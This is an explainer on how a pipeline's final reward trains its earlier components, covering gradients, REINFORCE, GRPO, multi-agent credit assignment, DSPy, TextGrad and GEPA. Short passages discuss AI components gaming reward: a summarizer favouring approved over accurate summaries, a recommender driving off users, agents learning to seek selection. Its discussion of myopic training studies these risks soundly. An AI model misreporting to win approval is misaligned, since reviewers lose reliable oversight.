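# How the final result of an AI pipeline trains its earlier components

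## Pipelines, outcome reward and the three routes upstream

An AI pipeline is a system of two or more components in which the output of one is input to another. In question answering, a common case, one component turns the user's question into a search query, a search engine fetches documents, and another component reads them and writes the answer. Many components are large language models, programs that continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but others can be search engines, code interpreters or image generators. Papers use several names for roughly the same thing. *PARM* (2026), a paper on reward models for pipelines, describes them as chains of language models that each handle one stage, such as interpreting data or verifying a result, and notes that the border with "multi-agent systems" is fluid. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025),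 a survey of 26 methods, uses the term "compound AI system".

The upstream component produces a message, and the downstream component uses it. The interface is what passes between them. It may be a vector (a list of numbers), a text, or a choice from a list, as when a router picks which of several models will answer a question.

Developers can change a language-model component through its weights or its prompt. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine which token is likely to come next. The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts writing, with instructions and sometimes worked examples. Lee and colleagues formalize this split by giving every component numerical parameters (weights, plus settings such as the randomness of its output) and textual ones. A component is "frozen" if its weights stay fixed while another component trains.

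An outcome reward scores only the final result of a pipeline. In *Rewrite What Matters*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite questions in many languages before a frozen model answers them, and the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. The rewriter's prompt includes an instruction to keep all the original facts and numbers, but the reward has no term for this.

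A local score, by contrast, measures how well one component does its own task, regardless of what happens downstream. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses one as part of its reward. A search query starts with a score of 1 and loses 0.5 if it runs over several lines, 0.5 if it opens with conversational chatter, and 0.25 if it exceeds 240 characters. The search results don't affect this score. It is a limited measure because it checks the query's form and ignores its meaning, but good local scores can be hard to find. *Large Language Models for Information Retrieval* (2023), another survey, notes that query rewriters often have no loss (measure of error) of their own, which is one reason developers train them on feedback from further down the pipeline.

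A component is myopic if developers have optimized it only for its own immediate task and not for later effects of its output. A rewriter trained on the tidiness check alone would be myopic, but the one that Qi and colleagues trained is not.

### Three routes from the result to the component

A route is a procedure by which the outcome reward changes an upstream component. The three main ones make different demands on the interface.

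Backpropagation is the usual way to train a neural network. The computer works backwards from the network's output to find how a tiny change in each weight would affect the final loss, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It can also adjust the weights of an upstream component this way, provided the interface between the components is differentiable, meaning that it consists of continuous values through which the computer can trace the effect of small changes. Ought, a research organization that builds AI tools for reasoning, gives the example of MuZero, a system that plays Go, chess and shogi. MuZero has one network that turns observations into an internal state, one that predicts the next state, and one that predicts the value of a position and the next move, and a single process trains all three together. Ordinary text passed between components blocks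 backpropagation, because a component either picks a word or doesn't, so the computer can't trace the effect of a slight change in that choice.

Policy gradients get around this by trial and error. The upstream component samples several messages, the rest of the pipeline runs on each of them, and an update to the upstream weights makes a message more probable if the final result was good and less probable if it was bad. The downstream component can stay a black box. Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017), in *Ask the Right Questions*, trained a question rewriter this way with no access to the answering system's parameters, activations or gradients. They also note that the feedback is noisy. A single score grades the whole message and doesn't show which word helped. *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2023) uses a simpler, related method as a warm-up before reinforcement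 learning: collect many rewrites, keep only those after which the downstream model answered correctly, and train the rewriter to imitate them.

Prompt optimization rewrites the instructions or examples in the components' prompts and leaves every model's weights unchanged. Some optimizers search, as MIPRO does by keeping a running statistical estimate of which combinations of instructions and examples lead to good final scores and favouring the promising ones in its next trials. Others use text feedback. In TextGrad, as Lee and colleagues describe it, one language model compares the pipeline's output with the expected answer and writes a criticism, another turns the criticism into suggestions for each component, and a third revises the prompts. Developers can use prompt optimization even if they rent a model through an online service and cannot change its weights, and they can read the prompts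 it produces.

### A rewriter and an answerer

Suppose a pipeline consists of a query rewriter, whose stated task is to rephrase the user's question, and an answerer, which sees only what the rewriter sends. The rewriter can send one of two messages. Message A is a faithful paraphrase with a local score of 0.9. Message B is a keyword query that drops the grammar and some of the nuance, and it has a local score of 0.7. The answerer succeeds 40% of the time after message A and 80% of the time after message B.

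| Message | Local score | Answerer's success |
|---|---|---|
| A, faithful paraphrase | 0.9 | 40% |
| B, keyword query | 0.7 | 80% |

Training on the local score favours A, while training on the outcome reward favours B. If the rewriter starts by sending each message half the time, the pipeline succeeds 60% of the time and the average local score is 0.8. If it learns to always send B, success rises to 80% and the average local score falls to 0.7. Developers could also train on a weighted average of the two, but with these numbers A scores higher only if the local score gets more than two thirds of the weight.

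The numbers are invented, and chosen so that the two scores disagree. If B were better on both, an observer who saw the rewriter drift towards B couldn't tell which score had caused it. The style of a query may not matter if only a machine reads it, but the lost 0.2 matters more if a person checks the messages to see what the system is doing, or if another component relies on them being paraphrases.

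Buck and colleagues observed something close to this in practice. They first trained their rewriter to paraphrase, then trained it with policy gradients on clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, using the quality of the final answer as the reward. The answering system stayed frozen. On test questions, the F1 score of its answers (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) rose from 31.0 with the paraphraser's top rewrite to 36.8 with the top rewrite after outcome training. The unaltered question scored 34.6, so paraphrasing had made the answers worse before outcome training. The rewriter's BLEU score, which measures overlap with paraphrases by people, fell from 11.4 to 8.6. The researchers measured BLEU on image captions, not on the quiz clues, but the two scores moved in opposite directions, as in the invented case.

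*Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018) shows how outcome training changed the system's rewrites of a clue asking for the count who wrote *War and Peace* and deeply influenced Gandhi. Before training, the system produced "Who influenced count wrote war?" Afterwards it produced "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" The earlier version reads more like a question, but it leaves out Gandhi and asks who influenced the count. The later version is barely English, but it repeats informative words, which raises the chance of a match with the right passage.

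### What "trained on the final result" can mean

The claim that an early component has learned to serve the final result can mean that the outcome reward reaches the component, that its behaviour shifts toward downstream success, or that it represents the downstream outcome and pursues it as a goal. Evidence for one of these often supports the next only weakly or not at all.

The outcome reward reaches a component such as the rewriter only if the answerer's success enters the calculation that updates that component's weights or prompt. Reading the training code usually settles this. Even a reward that reaches the component may carry no information. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* gives an example, with retrieval standing in for the final result. Its training method compares each rewrite with others in a group. If the reward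 counts only documents in the top three search results, a rewrite that brings the right document up to seventh place scores zero. When all the other rewrites in the group also score zero, there is no difference to learn from.

Measuring a shift in behaviour requires comparing the messages before and after training and checking that the new messages, rather than some other change, account for the better results. This is easiest with the downstream component frozen, since an answerer that trains alongside the rewriter may improve by itself. Final accuracy is a poor guide to how the components divide the work. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) found pipelines whose accuracy rose while components drifted from their assigned roles.

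The claim about goals is much stronger. To pursue the answerer's success, the rewriter would need something like an estimate of how the answerer will respond, and would have to choose its message by that estimate. It can send B every time without such an estimate, because training has made B probable. One test would be to replace the answerer with one that does better on full sentences, and to give the rewriter that information without training it further. A rewriter with a fixed habit would keep sending keywords, while one that aimed at success should switch to A, at least if it could use the information.

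The systems described so far seem to work more by habit than by modelling the answerer. After outcome training, 99.8% of the rewrites that Buck and colleagues analysed began with the words "What is name", whatever the question. Qi and colleagues used their trained rewriter, unchanged, with several other answering models and saw gains there too, which suggests that it had learned rewrites of general use. Either rewriter could still have some internal model of the answerer, but these results can be explained without one.

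*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between whether an incentive exists, whether a learner would discover it, and whether the learner acts on it. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would increase performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training experience, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner performs the behaviour. The paper's example is a news recommender that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. If some kinds of user are harder to predict than others, driving them away would raise accuracy, so the incentive is present. A myopic learning algorithm keeps it hidden because the algorithm's feedback leaves out how its recommendations affect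 who comes back. An outer training process that selects among recommenders by their later accuracy may reveal it. The recommender may still not pursue it, perhaps because working out which articles repel which users is too hard, or because there are easier ways to improve accuracy.

In the rewriter example, there is an incentive to send B whenever performance is defined as the pipeline's final accuracy. Training on the local score alone keeps this incentive hidden, while a policy gradient on the answerer's success reveals it. A rewriter that then sends B is pursuing the incentive, but "pursuing" describes only its behaviour, so a rewriter with no goal can do it. The analogy with the recommender is imperfect because the recommender changes its own future inputs, whereas the rewriter changes what another component receives. In both cases, though, the training procedure as well as the performance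 measure affects which behaviours a learner picks up. In the experiments of Krueger and colleagues, adding an outer loop of training was enough to reveal a hidden incentive.

A component trained only on its own task has no trained reason to influence later steps, because its training never rewarded it for doing so. This matters to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, because some safety proposals rely on it. David Lindner, a guest on the podcast AXRP (2025), describes training agents myopically, with human feedback on whether a plan looks good, so that they have no incentive to follow strategies people cannot understand. End-to-end training may give components a reason to influence later steps. Ought, which prefers to supervise the steps of a process rather than its results, warns that end-to-end training "messes with the meaning of the components".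 A keyword query is a harmless example, but the same pressure on a component that writes summaries for a human reviewer could favour whichever summary gets approved, accurate or not. Myopic training removes one cause of this, the reward for influencing later steps, but does not guarantee that it won't happen. A component can still affect later steps by accident, and Krueger and colleagues found even very simple learners hard to keep myopic. Researchers can test whether a given route restores that reward.

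## The mathematics of gradients and policy gradients across an interface

Backpropagation and policy gradients both change a component's weights by following a gradient, which lists how fast some quantity changes as each weight changes. For an upstream component, that quantity is the expected outcome reward.

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives a general method for computing such gradients when some steps are random. A stochastic computation graph is a diagram of a calculation, with an arrow wherever one quantity depends on another. Weights and other inputs enter from outside. Each deterministic node computes a fixed function of the quantities with arrows into it, and each stochastic node samples from a distribution that depends on those quantities. In the rewriter's pipeline, the arrows run from the rewriter's weights to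 its message, then to the answer, then to the reward.

Let θ be the rewriter's weights, m the message, R the reward on one run, and r(m) the average reward when the answerer receives m. For a given question, the expected outcome reward J depends on θ only through the message. How to differentiate J depends on the kind of message.

### Two derivations

Suppose first that the message is a vector that the rewriter computes as a smooth function of its weights, m(θ). Then J(θ) = r(m(θ)), and the chain rule of calculus gives

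dJ/dθ = dr/dm × dm/dθ

The gradient of the reward with respect to the rewriter's weights is a product of two factors. The first is how the reward changes when the message changes, and computing it requires derivatives through the answerer. The second is how the message changes when the weights change, which depends only on the rewriter. Backpropagation multiplies these factors starting from the reward, and a longer pipeline adds a factor for each component in between. Schulman and colleagues call this the pathwise derivative. It also works for random messages, as long as the randomness comes from a separate source and the message is a smooth function of that noise and the weights.

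Now suppose the rewriter samples its message from a list, or writes text. Then there is no dm/dθ. The weights do change the probability P(m; θ) of each message smoothly, though, and the expected reward is a sum over messages:

J(θ) = Σ P(m; θ) × r(m)

Only P depends on θ, so the derivative is Σ r(m) × dP(m; θ)/dθ. For text this sum has far too many terms to compute. But the derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P, so dP/dθ equals P × d log P/dθ, and

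dJ/dθ = Σ P(m; θ) × r(m) × d log P(m; θ)/dθ

This is an average over the messages that the rewriter sends, so developers can estimate it by sampling. They draw a message, run the rest of the pipeline, and multiply the reward R by d log P/dθ, which statisticians call the score function (unrelated to a local score). Reinforcement learning researchers call this estimator REINFORCE. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same R multiplies the term for every token.

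The main theorem of Schulman and colleagues combines the two formulas for graphs of any shape. Each sampled node that the weights reach directly contributes a score-function term, multiplied by the rewards downstream of it. Each reward that the weights reach through smooth functions alone contributes a chain-rule term. Programmers can compute the combined gradient by running ordinary backpropagation on a "surrogate loss". For the rewriter, this loss is the log-probability of the message times the observed reward, with the reward held constant. A policy gradient therefore also uses backpropagation, but only inside the upstream component.

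A local score appears in neither formula. How faithfully the rewriter paraphrases the question matters to these gradients only if it changes r(m).

### The rewriter's gradients

In this example, the rewriter has a single weight θ and sends message A, the faithful paraphrase, with probability sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as θ increases. Otherwise it sends message B. At θ = 0, it sends each message half the time. The slope of the sigmoid is P(A) × P(B), which is 0.25 here.

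The expected local score is 0.9 × P(A) + 0.7 × P(B), so its gradient is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.7) = +0.05, toward A. The gradient of the outcome reward is 0.25 × (0.4 − 0.8) = −0.10, toward B.

For the chain-rule version, suppose the rewriter sends the number z = P(A) itself, a blend of the two messages, and the answerer's success rate falls linearly from 0.8 at z = 0 to 0.4 at z = 1. Then dr/dz = −0.4 and dz/dθ = 0.25, so dr/dθ is their product, −0.10 again. Nothing is random, so one calculation gives the exact gradient.

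The policy gradient estimate equals −0.10 only on average. The score function is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A single run has four possible outcomes, because either choice can lead to a correct or a wrong answer.

| Message and result | Probability | Estimate | Estimate with baseline 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.2 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
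| A, wrong | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| B, correct | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| B, wrong | 0.1 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Average | | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Variance | | 0.14 | 0.05 |

A baseline is a number that developers subtract from the reward before multiplying it by the score function. The table uses 0.6, the pipeline's average success rate. Without a baseline, every correct answer makes its message more probable, including A's lucky successes, and failures have no effect. With one, failures also make their messages less probable. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average gradient, because the score function averages to zero. Probabilities must sum to 1, so any change that raises one lowers others. Schulman and colleagues prove that a baseline may depend on anything that the message doesn't influence.

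The baseline reduces the number of runs the rewriter needs from 56 to 20 for a standard error half the size of the gradient. The remaining variance of 0.05 comes entirely from chance in whether the answerer passes. If the reward were the true success rate, 0.4 or 0.8, instead of a pass or fail, every run would give an estimate of exactly −0.10.

The estimate also depends on the rewriter varying its messages. If it already sends A 99% of the time, the gradient shrinks to about −0.004, and B appears in only 1% of runs. A rewriter that always picks its most probable message can't learn this way, however much better B is, because it never sends B.

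### What breaks each route

A stop-gradient is an instruction in the training code to treat a value as a constant during backpropagation. A stop-gradient on a continuous message leaves the pipeline's output unchanged but sets the rewriter's outcome gradient to 0 instead of −0.10. Developers who want a myopic component can add one deliberately. In a policy gradient, a stop-gradient on the reward has no effect, since the surrogate loss already holds the reward constant, but one on the log-probability removes the update.

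Gradients can still pass through a frozen answerer to earlier components. The chain rule needs the derivative of the reward with respect to the answerer's input, and this derivative exists whether or not the answerer's weights change. Backpropagation fails if the programmers freeze the answerer by turning off derivative recording while it runs, or if they rent it through a service that returns only text. Policy gradients work in both cases.

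Some components have no useful derivatives. A slight change to a query either leaves a search engine's ranking unchanged or abruptly reorders it. A pass/fail grade has the same problem because it is a step function, which Schulman and colleagues use as an example of where the pathwise derivative is invalid. Developers can substitute something smooth, such as the probability that the answerer assigns to the correct answer, but then the rewriter trains on the substitute. Policy gradients don't need a substitute, because everything after the sampled message may be discontinuous or even unknown, as long as someone can run it and see the reward.

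When both methods apply, neither always gives the less noisy estimate. Schulman and colleagues note that the variance of the score-function estimate often grows in proportion to the number of sampled dimensions, which favours the chain rule for large messages. The chain rule does badly when tiny changes to the message have large, erratic effects on the reward.

### Making a discrete message continuous

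Two popular approximations estimate chain-rule gradients through discrete messages. Both need derivatives from the answerer, and both can give a gradient that points in the wrong direction.

The straight-through method sends a real, sampled message forward. On the way back it pretends that the message was the smooth probability, so it uses dz/dθ = 0.25 even though the actual message was either 0 or 1. This works in the straight-line example, where the slope is −0.4 everywhere. A real answerer has no reason to respond in a straight line to blends that nobody would ever send it. Suppose its success rate is

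r(z) = 0.8 − 0.4z + 2z(1 − z)(z − 0.5)

The two real messages still succeed 80% and 40% of the time, so the true gradient is still −0.10. But the curve now falls steeply at both ends, with a slope of −1.4, and rises in the middle, with a slope of +0.1. The straight-through method uses the slope at the ends and gives −0.35, which has the right sign but is 3.5 times the true size. Sending the half-and-half blend gives +0.025, which favors the worse message. If the curve rose at its ends, the straight-through gradient would also have the wrong sign.

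Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the log-probability of each option and then takes a softened maximum, with a temperature that controls how soft it is. At low temperature the message is nearly pure A or pure B, and at high temperature it is a blend. The message is a smooth function of the weights and the noise, so the pathwise derivative is valid for the blended pipeline, which differs slightly from the pipeline that will run after training. Lowering the temperature makes the gradient more accurate but noisier. In the straight-line example, a temperature of 1 gives an average gradient of about −0.067, a third too small, with a variance of only 0.001. A temperature of 0.1 gives −0.099, close to the true gradient, but the variance rises to about 0.06, slightly more than that of the policy gradient with a baseline.

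Developers can avoid the approximation by letting components exchange vectors for good, as some experiments with differentiable messages do.

### More components, more noise

Other components make the policy gradient noisier. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of several learners that act together, treats each component as an agent. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, measured how much the number of agents and their random exploration add to the variance of each agent's gradient. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, summarize the result for N agents that share a reward:

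variance ≈ (own noise) + (N − 1) × (noise from each other agent)

A rewriter's update depends on whether the answer was right, which also depends on every other random choice in the pipeline. When those other choices happen to lead to a right answer, the update makes the rewriter's message more probable, whether or not the message helped.

For a single pass/fail reward, the variance can't grow forever because the reward stays between 0 and 1. The gradient shrinks instead. Suppose a third component follows the answerer and ruins half of all results at random. The success rate falls to 20% after A and 40% after B, and the rewriter's gradient halves to −0.05. With a baseline at the new average of 0.3, the variance is still 0.05, so reducing the standard error to half the gradient now takes 80 runs instead of 20.

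One remedy is a better baseline. Kuba and colleagues derived the baseline that minimizes variance and found that it stabilized training on tasks from the game StarCraft and on simulated robots. Yang and Liu take a different approach for systems such as power grids, where engineers have a differentiable model of efficient states. Under their assumptions, adding the gradient toward such a state keeps the variance from growing with the number of agents. Training converged within 10 episodes on average with up to 1,500 agents. A pipeline that answers questions in text has no obvious equivalent of that model.

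Developers can also train a critic, a model that predicts the reward from an intermediate point. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) describes how critics can lower the variance and give a component local gradient estimates without running the whole model. If a critic is used only as a baseline, its inaccuracy doesn't bias the gradient as long as its prediction doesn't depend on the message being evaluated. When a critic replaces the final reward, however, its errors affect the rewriter's training.

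Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, needs no critic. The model writes several messages for the same question, and the group's average reward is the baseline. Suppose the rewriter sends A twice and B twice, and one of the A messages leads to a wrong answer. The average reward is 0.75, so the failure scores −0.75 and each success scores +0.25. GRPO then divides these scores by the group's standard deviation of 0.5, giving −1.5 and +0.5. The successful A pushes the rewriter toward A, but the failed A pushes it away three times as strongly, so the net effect is to make B more probable.

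Because the group average includes the message's own reward, the update before division is on average a quarter too small for groups of four, though it points in the right direction. If all four results agree, there is no update, which would happen in about 16% of groups in the rewriter example. The division changes the update more, because it weights groups differently depending on how much their results vary. Researchers have extended GRPO to pipelines with several trained modules.

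Like REINFORCE, GRPO assigns one score to a whole message. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, points out that this is crude but workable for a response of 500 tokens. Agents that use tools over many turns can produce more than 100,000 tokens, and then a bad tool call at the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of good calls after it.

Zhang also shows that logs of text, actions and results may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. In the proof, a hidden coin flip determines the action and every logged run succeeds, so the same log fits both a world where the action helps and one where it harms. This is a problem for anyone who assigns credit from old logs in which something unrecorded drove the choices. A rewriter that samples its own messages during training avoids this particular problem, because its choice between A and B is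 random for a given question.

### Which components should get the reward

So far every component has received the same final reward. In some systems, several components each propose an answer or a plan, and a router picks one. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove that rewarding only the component whose proposal was picked, which may seem fairer, changes what the components learn.

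Their theory covers both routers and chains. A router chooses among agents that work in parallel, and a chain such as planner, solver and critic has one agent at each layer. Each agent's update multiplies its score function by a training signal. The signal is "gradient-correct" if the update equals, on average, the gradient of the whole system's reward. Shared reward, which gives every agent the final score, is gradient-correct by the derivation above.

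Winner-take-all, which rewards only the selected agent, generally doesn't match an agent's reward to its contribution. Ben-Gal and Tong describe two agents and a router that picks agent 1's answer 80% of the time. If both answers are correct, agent 1 contributes nothing, since the system would have succeeded without it, but it receives 0.8 on average. If only agent 2 is correct, agent 1's presence cuts the system's success rate from 100% to 20%, so its contribution is −0.8, but its reward is 0. In both cases, agent 1's average reward equals its contribution plus the 0.8 it takes from agent 2.

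The general theorem follows from splitting the system's expected reward into the parts that each agent collects when selected. Winner-take-all follows the gradient of the agent's own part exactly but leaves out the effect on the other agents' parts, so its bias is the reward the agent displaces. The bias disappears if the router ignores the content of the answers, because then an agent can't get selected more often by changing what it writes. The biased case is important to the question of whether early components learn to serve the final result, because the component receives reward from the final result and still learns something else.

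Contribution signals subtract a baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's own output. As with the baseline of 0.6, this leaves the average gradient unchanged, so they can help only by reducing noise. Ben-Gal and Tong consider two ways to define a contribution. Removal compares the result with what would have happened without the agent, while retention compares it with the average result if the agent drew a fresh output. Many pipelines stop if a component such as the rewriter is deleted, so removal makes no sense for them, but retention always works. In the rewriter example, the retention baseline is again 0.6, so A's contribution is −0.2 and B's is +0.2.

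They also show that when agents interact, no fixed number per agent can describe their contributions. For example, if two agents succeed only when they work together, adding either one produces the entire gain if the other is already present and no gain if it is absent.

The noise in a gradient-correct signal of this kind has three parts: noise that no baseline can remove, the distance between the chosen baseline and the best one, and the error in estimating the signal. The estimation error can outweigh any gain from the other two parts, as it did in the first set of experiments.

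Ben-Gal and Tong trained three copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each copy had its own role and small set of trainable weights, and a learned router picked one answer. They measured the mean squared size of the update under each signal and divided it by the figure for shared reward, so a ratio below 1 means less noise than shared reward gives.

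| Signal | Early (update 25) | After training (update 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all (biased) | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Removal contribution, estimated | 1.90 | 15.4 |
| Removal contribution, exact | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Hybrid signal | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The exact contribution has little noise, but computing it requires grading answers that the router didn't pick, so it isn't available in training. The estimate corrects for the missing grades by dividing by the router's probability of picking each answer. Once the router becomes confident, some of these probabilities are tiny and the estimate becomes very noisy. The hybrid signal omits this division and approximates how good an answer is from how many of the other answers agree with it. It remains gradient-correct, and it was less noisy than shared reward at both stages. Under GRPO's division by the standard deviation, however, it was noisier than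 shared reward, at 1.92. Ben-Gal and Tong attribute this to the rescaling, which enlarges small updates again.

Nine of the eleven predictions they had registered about these measurements held. One failed prediction was that winner-take-all's average update would differ detectably from shared reward's. They had proved that this bias exists, but it was too small to detect through the noise. It did appear in eight tiny simulated systems where they could compute everything exactly, and winner-take-all ended below shared reward in all eight. The other failed prediction concerned a numerical check on one agent's score function, after which they changed how they computed it. On the data where they tried both versions, no noise figure changed by more than 1.8%.

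Less noise didn't improve training with three agents. Over seven runs per signal, average accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with shared reward, 3.3 with the hybrid signal and 3.4 with the removal estimate. These differences were well within the spread between runs. All four registered predictions about training failed.

Ben-Gal and Tong then designed a test in which noise should matter more, and committed the design, hypotheses and statistics to their code repository before collecting any data. Each team had nine agents: three untrained agents and three copies of each of two trained roles. Within a role, one copy learned from shared reward, one from winner-take-all and one from a removal estimate based on agreement between answers. The router picked uniformly at random, which keeps the division in the removal estimate from producing extreme values and removes winner-take-all's bias.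 All three signals therefore had the same average update and differed only in noise. They trained 21 teams for 500 updates each, and counted a copy as collapsed if it ended more than 5 points below the untrained model.

| Learning rate | Shared reward: gain (collapsed) | Winner-take-all: gain (collapsed) | Removal estimate: gain (collapsed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 points (0 of 10) | +2.1 (0 of 10) | +4.6 (0 of 10) |
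| 0.00001 | +2.8 (0 of 10) | +6.5 (0 of 10) | +4.9 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 (4 of 10) | +2.4 (1 of 10) | +8.3 (0 of 10) |
| 0.00004 | −45.2 (6 of 6) | −10.9 (3 of 6) | −7.5 (3 of 6) |
| 0.00008 | −58.4 (6 of 6) | −56.0 (6 of 6) | −49.7 (5 of 6) |

The registered test covered the first three learning rates. The removal estimate beat shared reward in 24 of 30 paired comparisons (p = 0.000075) and tolerated twice the learning rate. But much of its average lead of 8.8 points comes from the learning rate at which shared reward collapsed. When each signal had its own best learning rate, the lead was 5.5 points (95% interval 0.1 to 20). The second hypothesis, that the removal estimate would also beat winner-take-all, failed (21 of 30, p = 0.071). Under the registered rules, the third hypothesis, that winner-take-all would beat shared reward, was therefore not tested.

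The result is good evidence that noise from teammates can hold back or wreck training with a shared reward. It doesn't show that winner-take-all is safe, because the random router had removed that method's main fault. It also doesn't cover pipelines like the rewriter's, because these agents worked in parallel and never read each other's messages. There is still only theory on how much a contribution signal would help a planner whose output goes to a solver.

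### Reinforced behaviour and goals

The theory also doesn't show what a trained component is aiming at, if anything. J depends on the rewriter only through how often it sends each message, so on the training questions, a fixed habit and a model of the answerer get the same reward if they lead to the same messages. Training may still reach one more easily than the other, because the gradient also depends on how the weights produce the probabilities.

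In an appendix on safety, Ben-Gal and Tong write that the credit signal "defines what each agent is trained to want", and that winner-take-all trains agents to want to be selected. Their theorem supports the weaker claim that the winner-take-all update raises, on average, the reward an agent collects when the router selects it. An agent could earn this higher reward by learning whatever style the router favours, without representing the router or selection.

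## How prompt search and text feedback pass a final score upstream

Prompt optimization needs a runnable pipeline, a score for the final result, and a source of new prompts. It doesn't need derivatives through the answerer or the probability of each message. In the rewriter's pipeline, the optimizer can change two prompts, the rewriter's and the answerer's. DSPy, MIPRO, TextGrad and GEPA differ mainly in where the new prompts come from.

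### DSPy and MIPRO

DSPy is a framework for building pipelines of language models, in which each component has an instruction and a set of worked examples. It comes with several optimizers. The one that Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, used as a baseline takes its examples from the pipeline's own successes, which is called bootstrapping. On the rewriter's pipeline it would work like this:

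1. Run the pipeline on training questions and score each final answer.
2. Keep the runs that pass. From each one, save the question and message as an example for the rewriter, and the message and answer as an example for the answerer.
3. Draw random sets of up to eight examples, put them in the prompts, and measure the final score of each resulting pipeline.
4. Keep the pipeline with the best score.

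Every component in a passing run gets credit, whether or not it helped. Some developers filter rewrites the same way before reinforcement learning, but here the messages that pass the filter go into the prompt.

If the rewriter starts by sending A and B equally often, 20% of all runs are successes with A and 40% are successes with B, so two thirds of the saved examples show B. A rewriter that imitated them in proportion would raise the pipeline's success rate from 60% to 67%, and a second round would raise it to 72%, though real models don't necessarily imitate examples in proportion. In the other third of the examples, A happened to succeed. Random search helps filter these out. Among ten random sets of eight examples, at least one will contain seven or more B's about 89% of the time, and that set should tend to score well.

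MIPRO searches over instructions as well as examples. It starts with a pool of candidate instructions and example sets for each component. Each trial picks an instruction and an example set for both the rewriter and the answerer, runs the pipeline, and records the final score. With ten options for each of these four choices, there are 10,000 combinations, too many to test. MIPRO therefore uses a statistical method, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, which divides past trials into better and worse ones and favours options it estimates to be more common among the better trials than the worse. Because each trial sets both prompts, a rewriter that sends keywords can score well with an answerer instruction that suits keywords, even if neither change helps alone. The search can't go beyond its initial pool, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give in *MASPO* as a reason to generate new prompts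 during the search.

### TextGrad and GEPA

TextGrad gets new prompts from criticism, which it passes backwards through the pipeline:

1. The pipeline runs, and a language model or a program evaluates the final answer.
2. A critic model reads the answer and the evaluation, and writes how the answer should change.
3. The critic reads the message, the answer and the criticism of the answer, and writes how the message should change.
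4. The critic reads the rewriter's prompt, the message and the criticism of the message, and writes how the prompt should change.
5. An optimizer model reads the prompt and its criticism, and writes a new prompt.

TextGrad makes at most one extra model call for each arrow in the computation graph to produce the criticism. If several components use the same text, it collects the criticism from all of them.

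In their prompt experiments, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had GPT-4o criticize the weaker GPT-3.5's answers to three questions at a time. After each of 12 rounds, they tested the new prompt on a validation set, a separate group of questions, and kept it only if it did better than the previous one. Accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems rose from 72.9% to 81.1%, the same as with DSPy's bootstrapped examples. But each of these experiments optimized a single prompt whose output was the final answer, so they don't show whether criticism remains useful after passing through an intermediate message.

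GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, replaces the chain of criticisms with a record of the run. It divides the training questions into one group for feedback and another for selection, and keeps a pool of candidates. Each candidate is a full set of prompts for the pipeline. One round goes as follows:

1. Pick a candidate from the pool, and pick one of its components in rotation.
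2. Run the pipeline on a small batch of feedback questions. Record the component's inputs, outputs and reasoning, the score, and any text that the evaluation produced, such as a compiler's error messages.
3. Have a language model read this record and revise the component's prompt.
4. Run the revised pipeline on the same batch. If the score has risen, add the new candidate to the pool and score it on the selection questions.

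When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the selection questions.

Because GEPA rotates through the components, it doesn't identify which one is at fault. On the rewriter's turn, the model revises the rewriter's prompt even if the answerer caused every failure in the batch, and only the rerun can show that the revision was useless. In systems that search several times, the evaluator may also comment after each search, not only on the final result. A query writer that improves with these comments has learned partly from a local signal, so its improvement isn't clean evidence about the outcome reward.

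GEPA is also distinctive in how it picks the candidate to revise. Suppose candidate X answers questions 1, 2 and 3 correctly, Y answers 2 and 3, and Z answers only 4. A greedy search would keep revising X. GEPA drops Y, because X does at least as well on every question and better on one, but keeps Z, the only one that answers question 4. It then picks candidates in proportion to how many questions they have the top score on, so X gets three quarters of the revisions and Z one quarter. Z may contain advice that X lacks. An optional merge step can combine one candidate's rewriter prompt with another's answerer prompt.

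Agrawal and colleagues compared ways of picking candidates on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. Average scores rose by 12.4 points with GEPA's method, 6.1 with the greedy method, and 5.1 with a search that kept the top four candidates. The exact gains may not generalize beyond this model and these tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that variety in the candidate pool matters.

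### Selection and diagnosis

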